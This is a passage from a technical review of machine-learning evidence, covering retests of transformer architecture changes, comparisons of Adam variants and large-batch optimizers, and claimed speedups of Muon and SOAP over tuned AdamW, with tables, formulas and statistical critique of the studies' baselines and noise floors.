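A comparison at one size can miss changes that help only smaller or larger models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) used the same codebase to train more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the pretraining loss for four of their architectures.

| Size | Standard transformer | GeGLU | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
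|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | – |

The Evolved Transformer outperformed the standard model only at the smallest size. Performer, which approximates attention so that computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with text length, fell further behind the standard model at each larger size. Its loss improved by only 0.07 from Base to Large, compared with 0.14 for the standard transformer.

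GeGLU's lead over the standard model shrank from 0.12 at the Tiny size to nothing at XL, but part of the Tiny lead came from GeGLU having more parameters (26 million versus 16 million). At the Large size, where the parameter counts were nearly equal, GeGLU still led by 0.05. The only evidence that its advantage disappears is therefore one pair of XL runs.

Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results to measure how quickly loss improved with compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, followed by the Universal Transformer at 0.50 and GeGLU at 0.49. Performer's slope was 0.25. Architectures close to the standard one generally scaled like it, while those that differed more risked scaling worse. A change that does well in a small model can therefore do poorly in a larger one.

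### Newer changes at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues tested a newer set of changes on a decoder-only model, the type that continues a text. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two earlier successes, so most of the newer methods had to improve on a model that used both. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tasks, including common-sense questions, reading comprehension and predicting the last word of a passage. The baseline averaged 48.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. The team used that deviation as the noise floor for judging the other methods, most of which it ran once.

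The paper covers 20 methods, including the unmodified baseline. Of the 19 modifications, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. One of those seven, a cap on very large attention scores, almost never took effect because the texts were so short. It was therefore nearly a rerun of the baseline, yet it scored 0.25 points higher.

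Zhao and colleagues ran 19 tests, which gives the 62% chance of at least one false win calculated earlier, so they used the Bonferroni correction. Two gains remained significant after the correction. Softpick, which replaces the softmax in attention, gained 0.93 points, and HybridNorm, which normalizes before each attention layer but after each feed-forward layer, gained 0.67.

HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters. The team trained it with three seeds, and all three runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, meaning that their numbers grew too large for the computer to represent. Zhao and colleagues blame the normalization after the feed-forward layers, a known source of instability in deep networks. That is plausible, but in two of the three runs the logged gradient size showed nothing unusual before the collapse. The runs diverged soon after the learning rate peaked, and the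 team did not try a lower rate.

Even the two wins at 1.2 billion parameters are less certain than they appear after the correction, because the calculation treats the noise floor as exact although it comes from only three runs. In a t-test, which can allow for that uncertainty, HybridNorm's single run has a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect) of about 0.11 before any correction. Softpick had three runs, and the team's own t-test gives 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, the number of tests, raises this to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest losses, of 6 and 16 points, are far too big for this uncertainty to matter.

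A gain that misses a strict threshold may still be real. Twelve of the 19 changes scored above the baseline, and the seven of these that the team trained to completion at 3 billion parameters all still scored above it.

| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Selective attention + QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.18 |
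| Selective attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Sandwich normalization | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.49 | 0.93 |

QK-Norm applies RMSNorm to each query $q$ and key $k$ before comparing them, so the attention score becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(q)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

At the start of training, when the learned scales $\gamma$ equal 1, this score cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, however large the query and key become. Selective attention lets the model mask tokens that are no longer useful. Sandwich normalization normalizes before and after each layer. Squared ReLU squares the output of $\max(0,\cdot)$ in a feed-forward layer without a gate.

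These results are hard to reconcile with the headline. The average gain rose from 0.50 to 1.17 points on the retest, whereas the winner's curse would make it shrink. However, the seven results are not independent confirmations, because the team compared them all with a single run of the 3-billion-parameter baseline. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large by the same amount. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains, since the baseline score would have to be 0.93 points too low to erase even the smallest one. That would be more than four standard deviations if seed variance is the same as at 1.2 billion parameters, but nobody measured it at 3 billion.

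The order of the seven changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from sixth to first. Most methods had only one run, so much of this change may be noise.

### Versions that differ from the published methods

The Softpick that Zhao and colleagues tested is a different function from the one its inventors published. For attention scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, defined the weights as

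$$\frac{\max(0,\;e^{x_i}-1)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

The new function gives no weight to any token with a score of zero or less, and its weights need not add up to 1. Ordinary softmax weights must add up to 1, so models often put much of the weight on an unimportant first token, which the new function was meant to prevent. Zhao and colleagues instead computed $\max(0,\;\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i - 1/n)$, which subtracts the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. For softmax weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, this formula returns 0.45 for the first token and zero for the rest.

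In its inventors' own tests, the published version came within 0.004 of softmax's final training loss at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion. At that size, with softmax's hyperparameters, its loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on four tasks was about 2.5 to 6 points lower. Zuhri and colleagues found that 21% of the larger model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, were producing no output at the end of training, compared with 9% in the smaller model. The gain at Tencent is therefore evidence for a related function and does not replicate the published one.

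Hyper-Connections replaces the single vector that residual connections carry from layer to layer with several parallel copies, and learns how to mix them before and after each layer. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports that a version with four copies lowered the training loss of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by about 0.027 and raised its score on a science test by 6 points. Zhao and colleagues used two copies and left out the mixing before each layer, because their code did not give the method access to the layer's input. This reduced form lost 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and diverged at 3 billion, which is weak evidence about the full method. They suggest that the method may need a scale like 671 billion parameters, where they place the original gains, but *Hyper-Connections* reports gains at about 7 billion.

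### Similar loss, very different task scores

In the 2026 study, sigmoid attention had a validation loss of 2.547, only slightly above the baseline's 2.489, but its task average was 16 points lower than the baseline's, at 32.2.

Softmax attention weights sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the others, whereas sigmoid attention weights each token separately. Zhao and colleagues computed each weight as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i+b)/n$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $x_i$ is the token's attention score, $b$ is a learned number that starts at zero, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so with 1,024 tokens no token's weight can exceed 1/1,024, while softmax can put nearly all the weight on one token. The model can partly compensate by learning larger value vectors, but this also enlarges its averages over many tokens.

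This limit should hurt performance most when the answer depends on one earlier word. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy dropped from 42% to nearly zero. Such a failure can barely change the average loss, because most tokens are predictable without an exact lookup. For example, if 2% of tokens needed a lookup and the loss on each rose by 2.9, the average would rise by 0.058, the observed difference.

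Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that sigmoid attention spreads its weight too widely to select one token. This explanation cannot account for the whole drop, because the losses they report on the other 11 tasks, 3 to 8 points each, would together with LAMBADA lower the average by at most 10.8 points. Random guessing would score about 31 on this set of tasks, so the model did hardly better than chance, which is very odd given that it predicts held-out text almost as well as the baseline.

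The division by $n$ may also have distorted the evaluation. Training and validation used blocks of 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter. If the code divides by the length of the question, attention outputs become several times larger than in training. SSMax, which multiplies attention scores by $\log n$ and a learned factor, also depends directly on length. It lost 6 points, although its loss was only 3.0% above the baseline's. This explanation is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues report no test of it.

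The published form of sigmoid attention avoids the low ceiling. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, set $b=-\log n$ and do not divide by $n$. The weights still start out small, but a token with a high enough score can get a weight close to 1. In their 1-billion-parameter language models, sigmoid attention averaged 49.5 points on a set of tasks, against 49.4 for softmax. With longer texts it fell a point behind until they added a normalization layer to both models. With that layer, sigmoid scored 59.6 and softmax 59.0 at 7 billion parameters. They also found that dividing by $n$ works poorly without a suitable starting value for $b$ and a learned scaling of each layer's output. The 16-point drop is therefore a failure of one implementation, and the published method may well work.

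Even so, loss and task scores can diverge for reasons unrelated to such details. Tay and colleagues trained three models that reached the same pretraining loss of 1.61 but scored differently on SuperGLUE. The standard transformer scored 78.3. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, scored 68.0, and MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens without attention, scored 58.9. Many SuperGLUE questions require comparing two parts of the input, which is hard for an encoder without attention. This 19-point difference at equal loss is at least as striking as the gap Zhao and colleagues found, which they describe as several times larger than the one Tay and colleagues found.

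Across all the variants in the 2021 study, loss still predicted task performance fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for question answering. It is more reliable for changes to the feed-forward layer or normalization than for changes that limit which tokens the model can compare.

### Must a good trick work without retuning?

Both teams kept hyperparameters fixed on purpose. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should not depend much on them, and that if poor settings were the main problem, a few more methods should have done well by luck. Zhao and colleagues argued that if they tuned each method separately, a gain could come from the tuning, which was the confusion they wanted to remove. Many users also keep their settings fixed when they add a change to a working setup to see whether it helps.

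The objection is that shared settings favor the baseline, because they come from earlier work on standard transformers and nobody chose them for the new method. LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, lost 0.9 points in the 2026 study. Its inventors had tuned other hyperparameters together with that starting value, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may have learned too slowly under the shared settings. Narang and colleagues also made an exception to their own rule when they changed the optimizer for variants that used Rezero or Fixup, two unusual ways of setting up the network.

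In speech recognition, Ramapuram and colleagues tuned the softmax baseline extensively, then switched to sigmoid attention without retuning anything else, and it matched the baseline. A good replacement can therefore work with settings tuned for the original. But sigmoid attention needed the right starting bias and, in most cases, extra normalization and scaling, which a strict test of the change alone would have left out.

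The dispute is partly about which claim is being tested. A test with fixed settings fairly checks whether a change is an easy replacement, and most changes in these studies failed it. Failing it is weaker evidence against the underlying idea. The evidence against the Universal Transformer is stronger than the evidence against LayerScale because the Universal Transformer still performed worse after 25 attempts to improve it.

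Fixed settings can also make a modification look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models with the same learning rate as the 1.2-billion ones and did not check whether it suited the larger baseline. Ramapuram and colleagues found that QK-Norm makes language models much less sensitive to the learning rate, and the top three changes at 3 billion parameters all included QK-Norm. If the shared rate was a poor choice for the larger baseline, part of QK-Norm's gain came from this lower sensitivity, and tuning the baseline's learning rate might achieve the same improvement. Separate learning rate searches for the baseline and QK-Norm, with several seeds each, would show how much of the gain remains.

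## Adam variants compared under equal tuning budgets

Between 2017 and 2021, several teams compared Adam with simpler optimizers and with its proposed successors. Unlike the transformer retests above, these comparisons included tuning for each method, and the winning optimizer often depended on which hyperparameters the team chose to tune. On small problems, the best-known variants of Adam showed no consistent advantage over Adam.

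### The case against Adam

Adam is an adaptive method, meaning it gives each parameter its own step size based on past gradients. Wilson et al. (2017) argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that models trained with adaptive methods predict new data worse than models trained with SGD, even when they fit the training data equally well or better.

"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" (Wilson et al., 2017) constructs a simple classification problem on which adaptive methods generalize worse than SGD. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and a few more features appear in that example only. Adaptive methods divide by the size of past gradients, so a feature that appears once gets as large a weight as the first feature. If all learned weights have size $\tau$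 and most training labels are positive, the prediction for a new example is $\tau(y+2)$, which is positive for both labels, so the model labels everything positive. SGD gives the first feature more weight and makes no errors unless negative examples outnumber positive ones by three to one or more.

Wilson and colleagues then compared optimizers on four real tasks, with five seeds each. On CIFAR-10 image classification, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, while the best adaptive method, RMSProp (essentially Adam without momentum), had 9.60%. That gap is about ten times the standard deviation across seeds. The other tasks gave weaker evidence. RMSProp came close to SGD at predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and on one of two sentence-parsing tasks SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11.

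Every optimizer received a similar search over at least five initial learning rates and several decay schedules. All other hyperparameters, including Adam's $\epsilon$, kept their default values because a full search would have taken too much compute.

### Four changes to Adam

Nadam, which Timothy Dozat proposed in 2016, gives Adam a different form of momentum, named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. Leaving out the bias correction, it replaces $m_t$ in Adam's update with

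$$\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this raises the weight of the newest gradient from 10% to 19%. Nesterov's method is attractive in theory because it has the best possible convergence rate on smooth, strongly convex (bowl-shaped) functions, but a neural network's loss is not such a function.

AMSGrad came from an error in the original proof that Adam converges. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the error and gave examples in which Adam moves to the worst possible point. In one of them, a single parameter $x$ can range from −1 to 1. Its gradient is +1010 once every 101 steps and −10 on the other 100. Over a full cycle the gradients sum to +10, so the best value is $x=-1$, but Adam ended up at +1. The large gradient enlarges $v_t$, the average that Adam divides by, just when that gradient takes effect. As $v_t$ fades, the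 small gradients count for more and together outweigh the large one. AMSGrad divides by the largest average so far:

$$\bar v_t = \max(\bar v_{t-1},\, v_t)$$

The divisor then stops shrinking between large gradients, and $x$ moves to −1. An earlier version of the paper won one of three best-paper awards at ICLR 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). The theoretical point has held up, and *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) notes that AMSGrad and similar methods often have better provable guarantees than Adam. Reddi and colleagues made a more modest practical claim, reporting results equal to or better than Adam's on logistic regression and two small networks in what they called a preliminary study.

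Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2019) proposed AdaBound in *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Dynamic Bound of Learning Rate* to close the gap with SGD that Wilson and colleagues had reported. They examined an image model near the end of training with Adam and found effective learning rates from below 0.01 to above 1,000. AdaBound keeps each parameter's rate $\alpha/\sqrt{v_t}$ between a lower and an upper bound, which start at zero and infinity and converge to the same value. Training therefore begins as Adam and gradually turns into SGD with momentum. They said that this removed the gap and kept Adam's fast start. They also cited two studies in which AMSGrad brought no clear improvement over Adam.

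RAdam addresses the start of training. After only a few steps, $v_t$ rests on very few gradients, so dividing by its square root gives erratic step sizes. Practitioners usually deal with this through warmup. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, removed warmup from a small translation model, its training loss ended near 10 instead of below 3. RAdam instead multiplies each step by

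$$r_t = \sqrt{\frac{q(\rho_t)}{q(\rho_\infty)}}, \qquad q(\rho) = \frac{(\rho-2)(\rho-4)}{\rho}, \qquad \rho_\infty = \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}, \qquad \rho_t = \rho_\infty - \frac{2t}{\beta_2^{-t}-1}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is roughly the number of past gradients that $v_t$ averages over. While $\rho_t$ is at most 4, RAdam does not divide by $\sqrt{v_t}$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this covers the first four steps, and the factor is about 0.02 at step 5, 0.22 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000.

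Because RAdam's correction $r_t$ is the same for every parameter and depends only on $t$ and $\beta_2$, Adam with a suitable warmup schedule takes the same steps as RAdam from step 5 onward. RAdam can therefore hardly beat an Adam baseline with well-tuned warmup, although it does save the tuning. Liu and colleagues also reported accuracies on ImageNet, a large image recognition dataset, of 67.6% for RAdam, 66.5% for Adam and 69.9% for SGD. *NOVAK* (2026) builds RAdam's correction into a new optimizer.

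### Wider searches remove SGD's advantage

Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 comparison using Wilson and colleagues' released code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSProp had higher test error. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In their own training setup, tuning the learning rate schedule was enough to close the gap.

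Choi and colleagues reversed some other rankings. DeepOBS, a 2019 collection of standard test problems for optimizers, had reported results with only the learning rate tuned. Under that protocol, they also found that Adam did worse than momentum on an image task and that plain SGD was slightly ahead of both on *War and Peace*. After they tuned all the optimizers' hyperparameters, Adam did better than momentum and momentum did better than SGD on both tasks. This order follows from the inclusion argument given earlier, since Adam can imitate momentum if $\epsilon$ is free to grow.

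Wilson and colleagues use a classification example to prove that adaptive methods can generalize badly. The example has the same limitation as their experiments because its analysis leaves out $\epsilon$, and a user who tunes $\epsilon$ can reach a different solution from the one it describes. Choi and colleagues refuted the general claim, but they did not explain every result behind it because they did not rerun the two parsing tasks.

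Optimizers still differed after equal tuning. On a transformer language model, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target loss, and a quarter as many as SGD to match SGD's final result. None of the most general methods (Adam, Nadam and RMSProp) consistently beat the others. Nadam had the best ImageNet accuracy, 77.1%, but with $\epsilon = 9475$. At that value it should behave almost like ordinary Nesterov momentum, so the result is little evidence for adaptive step sizes.

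### What a limited budget buys

Prabhu Teja S and colleagues asked which optimizer does best for someone who can run only a certain number of trials. Their nine tasks were six image problems, two text problems, and an artificial quadratic function. Two of the image problems used autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and regenerate images. For each task and optimizer, they trained models with many random settings and estimated the expected best result for each number of trials.

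At every budget, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most likely of four main options to give the best result. The other three were tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters and two versions of SGD with momentum. On average, the SGD versions were about 20% worse than learning-rate-only Adam at small budgets and about 10% worse at large ones. Adam with everything tuned came within 2–3% at large budgets, but its results varied more, and an unlucky search could still give a poor result. With enough trials, SGD became the better choice on CIFAR-100 (the 100-class version of CIFAR-10) and *War and Peace*.

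Two design choices may have influenced these figures. The team set its search ranges by running broad searches on the DeepOBS tasks and keeping settings that performed within 20% of the best result, so the ranges partly reflect the tasks later used to compare the optimizers. It also stopped a run once validation loss had failed to improve for more than two passes through the data, which may favor optimizers that improve quickly at first. In one of the parsing experiments by Wilson and colleagues, SGD needed 18 passes to reach a score that Adam reached in six, but then overtook Adam.

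### Fifteen optimizers on eight problems

The largest of these comparisons is *Descending through a Crowded Valley* by Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021). They listed more than a hundred published optimizers and tested 15 popular ones, including Adam, Nadam, AMSGrad, RAdam, AdaBound, RMSProp, SGD and two forms of momentum. They used eight problems from DeepOBS: four image classifiers, two image autoencoders, a character model of *War and Peace* and an artificial quadratic function.

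The team tested each optimizer with tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs. The single run used the optimizer's default settings. The budgets of 25 and 50 used random search, and the budget of 75 added 25 runs in a narrower range around the best settings from the first 50. They combined every budget with four learning rate schedules: constant, a smooth decay, a decay with periodic restarts, and one that rises, stays level and falls. They tuned with one seed and then ran the chosen settings with ten.

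This makes $15\times8\times4\times4 = 1{,}920$ configurations and 53,760 training curves. Each combination of optimizer, problem and schedule had 112 runs. Tuning used 75 of them, and the other 37 brought the default and chosen settings up to ten seeds each.

No optimizer was best on every problem. Adam remained competitive, and none of the newer methods beat it significantly and consistently. Nesterov momentum often did better than Adam on image classification, and RMSProp did best on *War and Peace*. Tuning with 50 runs improved the median result by about 3.4% over the default settings. Tuning with 75 runs and using a learning-rate schedule that rises and then falls improved it by about 5.2%, though individual cases varied widely.

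Schmidt and colleagues also compared every untuned optimizer with every tuned one. No tuned optimizer beat all the untuned ones consistently across the problems, so tuning a single optimizer was not clearly the best strategy. Running several untuned optimizers once each and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. Even the better of two untuned methods, Adam and AdaBound, usually fell within the range of the tuned results, except on the autoencoders.

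Schmidt and colleagues suggest that trying several optimizers with default settings can substitute for tuning one because each optimizer has an implicit learning rate schedule, so switching optimizers resembles trying another schedule. Adam's defaults also benefit from earlier work on similar problems, since Kingma and Ba had tested Adam on two datasets in this benchmark, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Schmidt and colleagues warn that the shortcut may fail on quite different tasks, such as training transformers.

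Some optimizers had poor default settings in the benchmark. AMSGrad did badly without tuning, but its default learning rate was 0.01, ten times Adam's, which could explain the result even if its update rule is sound.

### LARS and LAMB at large batch sizes

Larger batches let more processors work in parallel, so a run can take fewer steps. LARS and LAMB were designed for this purpose. They add layer-wise normalization to momentum and Adam, respectively. For a layer with weights $\theta^{(l)}$ and proposed update $u^{(l)}$, the basic form is

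$$\theta^{(l)} \leftarrow \theta^{(l)} - \eta\,\frac{\lVert\theta^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert u^{(l)}\rVert}\,u^{(l)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each layer then changes by the same proportion of its size. LARS became the usual choice for a prominent speed contest on ImageNet, and LAMB's inventors said that Adam could not match it at batch sizes above 16,384.

*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) matched the results of LARS and LAMB using standard optimizers. On ImageNet, the goal was 75.9% accuracy after 2,512 steps with 32,768 images per batch. The published LARS setup had a median accuracy of 75.97% and reached the goal in 35 of 50 runs. Nesterov momentum had the same median and reached the goal in 34.

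Getting there took a long series of searches, along with details that the team found in the LARS code. For example, the code exempted certain parameters from the penalty on large weights, which turned out to be extremely important for both optimizers. The shape of the warmup alone could decide the winner, as these median accuracies over 50 runs show:

| Warmup | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
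| Linear | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic | 75.92% | 75.69% |

With linear warmup, only LARS reached the goal, and with quadratic warmup, only Nesterov momentum did. When Nado and colleagues allowed 6,000 steps and used a simple schedule, LARS reached 76.9% and Nesterov momentum 76.7%.

The comparison between Adam and LAMB used BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. With a batch size of 32,768, BERT trained with Adam scored 91.58 on a question-answering test, against the published 91.48 with LAMB. Adam also worked at a batch size of 65,536. The LAMB paper had taken its Adam baseline from BERT's public code, which lacked Adam's bias correction and contained a mistake that made the learning rate jump after warmup. More than 3,000 copies of that code on GitHub had the same mistake.

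Adam's 0.1-point lead over LAMB refutes the claim that Adam fails at these batch sizes. It does not show that Adam is better, because Adam, the baseline, was newly tuned, while LAMB's scores were the published ones. Nado and colleagues likewise did not claim that Nesterov momentum beats LARS.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence is strongest for small problems. The slowest task in the benchmark by Schmidt and colleagues took five and a half hours on one older graphics processor. Neither that benchmark nor the one by Prabhu Teja S and colleagues included a transformer. Choi and colleagues trained a transformer language model, and Nado and colleagues pretrained BERT, but neither group compared Adam with AMSGrad, RAdam or AdaBound on those models.

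The results also depend on the search ranges. Schmidt and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 1 for nearly every optimizer. They kept Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default, so Adam could not approximate momentum, which may explain why it did worse than Nesterov momentum on image tasks.

The benchmark could also have missed small gains. Schmidt and colleagues retuned two of the optimizers with new seeds and found that the average results shifted. They warned that such shifts can change rankings on individual problems. A variant that was consistently 0.5% better might not stand out from this noise, so the results are stronger evidence against large, general improvements from these variants than against small ones.

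All 15 optimizers treat each parameter separately. The team's longer list included Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, but they left such methods out of the tests. They were referring to minor variations when they said "there are now enough optimizers", and they encouraged work on structurally new methods. Their tests therefore don't show whether matrix-based optimizers improve on AdamW in language model training.

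### Why AdamW lasted

AdamW was not among the 15 optimizers either, and the benchmark fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights, so it could not have shown AdamW's benefit. By then other researchers were already treating AdamW's separate weight decay as standard. Liu and colleagues used it for both Adam and RAdam in 2019, and Nado and colleagues used it for the Adam runs that matched LAMB.

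One likely reason is that tuning ordinary Adam cannot reproduce what AdamW does. A weight penalty in the loss makes Adam shrink weights with large gradients less than others. If $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another of equal size, the penalty shrinks the second weight 100 times as much. No single value of $\lambda$ corrects this for both. A very large $\epsilon$ would even out the shrinkage, but it would also remove Adam's individual step sizes. By contrast, ordinary Adam with a warmup schedule can reproduce RAdam's correction.

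AdamW is also easy to adopt because it needs no extra memory, almost no extra computation and no new hyperparameters, whereas AdaBound adds two. Loshchilov and Hutter argued that it also makes tuning easier, because the best weight decay depends less on the learning rate. These advantages may help explain why AdamW is still used, but none of the comparisons above tested them directly.

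## Claimed speedups over AdamW in language model pretraining

The comparisons of Adam variants left out matrix-based optimizers and included little testing on language models, where researchers have since made their largest claims. Between 2023 and 2025, papers reported that Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW and Muon trained language models about twice as fast as AdamW. Others claimed speedups of 1.4× for SOAP and 3× for DION. Retests from 2025 onward found much smaller gains over a well-tuned AdamW, but they disagree about how much of the gain remains in larger models.

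### How Muon and SOAP work

The gradient $G$ of a weight matrix $W$ has the same shape as $W$ and, like any matrix, has a singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values, which measure how strongly $G$ links each pair. A few singular values are often far larger than the rest, so a plain gradient step changes $W$ mainly along those few directions.

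Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, evens out these strengths. It first adds up past gradients as momentum:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$$

It then divides $M_t$ by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that no singular value exceeds 1. Starting from this matrix $X_0$, it repeats a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times. Akhtar and colleagues give the standard form:

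$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k, \qquad (a,b,c) = (3.4445,\,-4.7750,\,2.0315)$$

Each iteration leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and replaces every singular value $s$ with $as+bs^3+cs^5$. A singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. One that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77. The stronger direction began with 50 times the strength of the weaker one and ends with only 1.1 times as much. The result $O_t$ is therefore close to $UV^\top$, in which all singular values equal 1. Computing $UV^\top$ exactly is slow, while the iteration needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Muon finally updates the weights, with the same kind of weight decay as AdamW:

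$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, O_t - \eta\lambda W_t$$

Muon handles only the matrices inside the transformer blocks. AdamW still updates the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

SOAP keeps Adam's update but applies it in different coordinates. It maintains running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, which record how the gradient's rows and columns vary together. The eigenvectors of these averages, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, define a rotation. SOAP rotates the gradient, runs Adam on it, and rotates the result back:

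$$\Delta W = -\eta\, Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}\big(Q_L^\top G\, Q_R\big)\,Q_R^\top$$

If $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are identity matrices, SOAP is the same as Adam. SOAP needs considerably more memory than AdamW because it stores $L$, $R$ and their eigenvectors as well as Adam's two averages.

SOAP and Muon both descend from Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 that computes $L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, show how close the methods are. Without running averages, $L = GG^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and $R = V\Sigma^2V^\top$, so Shampoo's update becomes

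$$\big(U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma V^\top\big)\big(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top\big) = UV^\top$$

Muon approximates this matrix. SOAP's update reduces to the same matrix if the averages are removed, so it makes sense that the two optimizers often perform alike.

### AdamW with a full search

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent. They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. For AdamW on a model with 300 million parameters, doubling the warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

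They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. The Chinchilla amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 DeepMind study found to be roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train on much more, so an optimizer that helps only at 20 tokens per parameter may be of little use to them.

The weak baseline came from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which many optimizer papers had copied for models of about 100 million parameters. The recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and changing only this number made AdamW almost twice as fast. The papers that proposed MARS and Cautious AdamW, which both claimed 2× speedups, had used this recipe, as had an earlier paper by several members of the Stanford team. The SOAP paper tuned its baseline in a separate hyperparameter search, and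 its claimed speedup of 1.4× was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Copying one optimizer's settings to another also gave misleading results. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer found by automated search. Mid-run comparisons were unreliable too, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross while the learning rate decays.

The table gives final validation losses after tuning.

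| Parameters | Data (multiple of Chinchilla) | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1× | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.487 |
| 130 million | 8× | 3.262 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 520 million | 1× | 3.110 | 3.073 | 3.079 |
| 520 million | 8× | 2.913 | 2.900 | 2.899 |

At 520 million parameters, Muon's lead over AdamW in loss fell from 0.037 to 0.013 as the data grew eightfold. Its speedup did not fall, because extra data also lowers AdamW's loss less in longer runs. Doubling the data from about 10 to 21 billion tokens lowered AdamW's loss by 0.087, while doubling it from 42 to 85 billion lowered it by only 0.045.

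In models with up to 520 million parameters, matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while optimizers that treat each parameter separately stayed below 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times, and AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which requires much less extra computation, matched them. The gain disappeared from task scores at eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, where AdamW averaged 67.2 points on ten tasks and Muon averaged 67.0.

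The result at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain than the others because a full hyperparameter search there would have taken too much compute. Wen and colleagues instead predicted the best hyperparameters from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW at the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, where it came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they did not check it for Muon. At eight times that amount of data, lowering the loss by 0.003 takes about 6% more data, according to their fitted curve for AdamW. If Muon's predicted hyperparameters raised its loss by only slightly more than 0.003, they could have hidden a good part of its gain.

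### Sophia and the badly shuffled data

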